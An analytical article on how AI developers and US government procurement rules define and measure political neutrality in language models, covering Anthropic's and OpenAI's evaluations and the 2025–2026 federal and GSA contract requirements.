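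Treating neutrality as a matter of degree makes it a more practical goal, but a company still has to choose between definitions. For example, if the company makes a model more accurate about climate change, the two climate essays become less alike.

The eight approximations apply at three levels. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. Across all its answers, it can treat users alike or reflect each user's politics, or its developer can publish its known leanings. The last approximation concerns the market as a whole, where users could choose among models with different politics. Fisher and colleagues express this as a requirement that the models' answers vary by more than some amount k:

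Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k

Variance measures how far apart the models are, but not where they are on the left-right scale. Three models at 2, 6 and 10 points left of centre have the same variance as one at 4 points left, one at the centre and one at 4 points right. A market in which every model leaned left could therefore meet the definition. To rule this out, the definition would also need a condition on the average, which requires a baseline.

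Users can choose sensibly among slanted models only if they know the slants. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a model's leanings on economic and social questions and possible sources of those leanings, such as its training data and the people who rated it. Since wording can change a model's measured position, the label would also have to state which questions produced the result. Its protection would still be limited, as the researchers cite evidence that slanted models can influence people who know about the slant.

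They also examined which approximations four models already used. When asked for political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3 percent of its answers, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side in 20.8 percent. But GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and two people checked only 15 answers per dataset, with 75 percent agreement, so these figures could be well off. The format of the request also matters, since IssueBench found that a smaller OpenAI model often took sides in ordinary writing tasks.

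The same experiment included 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers wanted direct answers to these, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 68.8 percent of cases and avoided the question in 16.7 percent. Those responses were failures by the researchers' standard, though they would be successes if neutrality meant never taking sides. Anyone scoring a model for neutrality therefore has to decide first which questions call for it.

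### How Anthropic scores pairs of answers

Anthropic's main measure uses pairs of mirrored requests. For its November 2025 evaluation, it made the pairs by combining 150 topics with nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence. The grader then scored the answers on three criteria.

Even-handedness is the most important of the three measures. The grader checks whether the model's answers for the two sides are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model fails if it defends one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points. The second measure, opposing perspectives, is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side, for instance in a sentence beginning with "however". The third is how often the model refuses.

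| Anthropic's results, November 2025 | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 acknowledged the other side almost as often as Grok 4 but scored 30 points lower on even-handedness, so the two measures capture different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness but acknowledged the other side less often than any other model in the table.

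A higher score for opposing perspectives may not be better, since a user who asks for a debate speech may not want the other side's case in it. The score also averages the two political sides, so a model that added caveats to 90 percent of its conservative essays and 2 percent of its liberal ones would score 46 percent, the same as Opus 4.1. The even-handedness score should reflect a gap that large, but reporting caveats and refusals separately for each side would show it directly.

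The comparison between companies is also weakened because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their usual system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's system prompt included an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably change the results. GPT-5's lower score may therefore partly reflect the missing instructions. Gemini's first place is more impressive because it also ran without them.

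In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent on even-handedness with no system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. If each of the 1,350 pairs counts equally, failures fell from about 69 to about 23, too large a drop to attribute to chance. Refusals also fell, from 5.1 to 2.1 percent.

The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Both matter, but people may rely more on a model's account of the evidence. The 2025 evaluation gave all pairs equal weight, and Anthropic suggested that an ideal evaluation might give more weight to topics of greater public concern. An evaluation could also weight tasks by how often people ask for them.

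Anthropic trains and tests Claude against much the same standard of neutrality. Since early 2024, it has rewarded Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A high score is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but it should do little to convince someone who defines neutrality differently that Claude is neutral.

Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. This would allow a more demanding test of neutrality. Researchers could show Republicans two defences of a Republican policy, one by Claude and one by a committed Republican, and ask which is which, then do the same with Democrats. If one side spotted Claude's version much more easily than the other did, the model would understand or represent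 that side less well, even if a model grader rated the two essays as equal.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's method looks for bias within each answer. OpenAI divides it into five kinds, which it calls axes:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's view in a way that goes beyond factual disagreement, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: echoing the user's political stance and amplifying it.
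- Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: stressing one legitimate view and neglecting others, unless the user asked for one side.
- Political refusals: declining a political request without a valid reason under OpenAI's published rules for its models.

This list combines several definitions of neutrality. The model should not take sides unprompted, but it may write a one-sided text on request, and it should not refuse a request just because the subject is political. It may echo the user's tone but should not strengthen the user's political views. In OpenAI's results, the most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare.

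A model could do well on these axes and fail Anthropic's test. For example, it might answer a liberal in four detailed paragraphs and a conservative in one, without giving an opinion or leaving out a major view in either answer. Each answer might pass on its own, but the pair would be uneven. Conversely, if a model inflamed both users equally, its answers could look even-handed as a pair but score badly for escalation. OpenAI does compare its scores for liberal and conservative prompts, but this reveals a difference in helpfulness only if the less helpful answer is itself scored as biased.

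Zero is also not a realistic target on OpenAI's scale, because even the reference answers the company created to illustrate its standard did not score 0. It makes more sense to compare a model's scores with those of the reference answers. The GPT-5 models showed less bias than GPT-4o and o3 on all five axes, although the grader was also a GPT-5 model.

### The US government's definition

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological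 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The order therefore draws on accuracy, not taking sides and doing what the user asks, and adds a test of intent. There is a reasonable case for this combination, since an official who uses a model to summarise evidence needs the facts, and one who asks for the arguments against a policy should get them. But the order names only one dogma, which its drafters associate with the left. A neutral rule would apply equally to dogmas of the right, and officials who follow the example may look harder for left-wing dogma than for right-wing dogma.

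The word "intentionally" also makes the rule hard to enforce by measurement. A model can pick up a slant from its training text without anyone planning it, so finding a slant in an audit does not prove that the developer broke this part of the rule. A company that openly sold a conservative model might satisfy the sentence about visible judgements but fail the requirement to be nonpartisan.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), that repeat the two principles but leave out the reference to DEI. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a document summarising the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the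 principles.

For some uses, an agency may also request a model's system prompts, a description of its content filters, or details of changes made to comply with foreign rules. It can also ask for the methods and results of bias tests, such as tests using prompt pairs on political topics. Contracts must let the agency end them if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo does not bind national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

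Vought's memo doesn't prescribe a test or set a passing score. One vendor could submit an even-handedness score of 98 percent and another a bias score of 0.1, and the agency couldn't tell which model was more neutral. In practice, the memo mostly requires disclosure. That is sensible while nobody agrees on a definition of neutrality, and it keeps the government from declaring official answers to political questions. But each agency has to decide for itself what counts as a violation.

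### How agencies applied the order in 2026

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers, goes further than the memo. Vendors must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias, and the department lists prompt-pair analysis among the independent tests it expects. The letter defines bias by results, as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", but its definition of ideological neutrality forbids intentional partisan judgements. A model with an accidental slant could therefore be biased under the first definition even if its developer complied with the second.

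The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, first proposed a stricter contract clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and dropped the exception for judgements that users request or can see. Read strictly, it might have applied to a model trained to write one-sided speeches on request. Another provision barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies, so a model that declined both healthcare essays might have breached the contract.

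The draft would have allowed the government to test models with its own benchmarks and keep the questions and methods secret. Secrecy keeps vendors from training a model to pass the specific questions, but it also means they cannot check whether a low score comes from a slanted model or a slanted test. If the government ended a contract because a vendor failed to comply with the principles, the vendor would have had to pay reasonable costs of removing the system.

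Will (2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major concerns about a revised draft of the GSA's AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

GSA then removed most of the disputed language, including the ban on partisan judgements. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty. Vendors must still report any change that materially increases bias within seven days, and the government may suspend a model at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and does not cover language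 models that contractors use only in their internal systems.

The government kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", but the clause does not make clear what that term means. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but fears that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and reject the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees less room for political misuse than in earlier drafts, though he thinks an administration could still interpret accuracy and objectivity to suit its agenda. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts because she considered the original requirement "unworkable" technically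 and contractually.

GSA could answer part of McSherry's objection by publishing a definition of neutrality. For example, it could send models neutrally worded requests on disputed issues and count the answers that argue for only one side, as IssueBench did. Officials would still have to list the issues they consider disputed, but vendors and the public could then examine that list.

On 20 October, a day after GSA's pared-back clause took effect, the Pentagon's acquisition policy office sent out templates for writing the "Unbiased AI Principles" into contracts. Harper reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, though each part of the department may adapt the wording to the purchase and its level of risk. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and through GSA may therefore face an explicit neutrality requirement in its Pentagon contract but only a factual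 accuracy requirement in its GSA contract.

All these rules concern models that agencies buy, and Vought's memo expressly excludes the regulation of other uses. Companies might still change their public chatbots to please a large customer. Brookings warned in 2025 that political pressure to make chatbots more conservative would undermine trust in them, but found that only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The campaign may have affected the timing of the publicity, but it can't explain the whole effort, since Anthropic was already training Claude for even-handedness in 2024 and reporting political bias assessments in February 2025, five months before the order.
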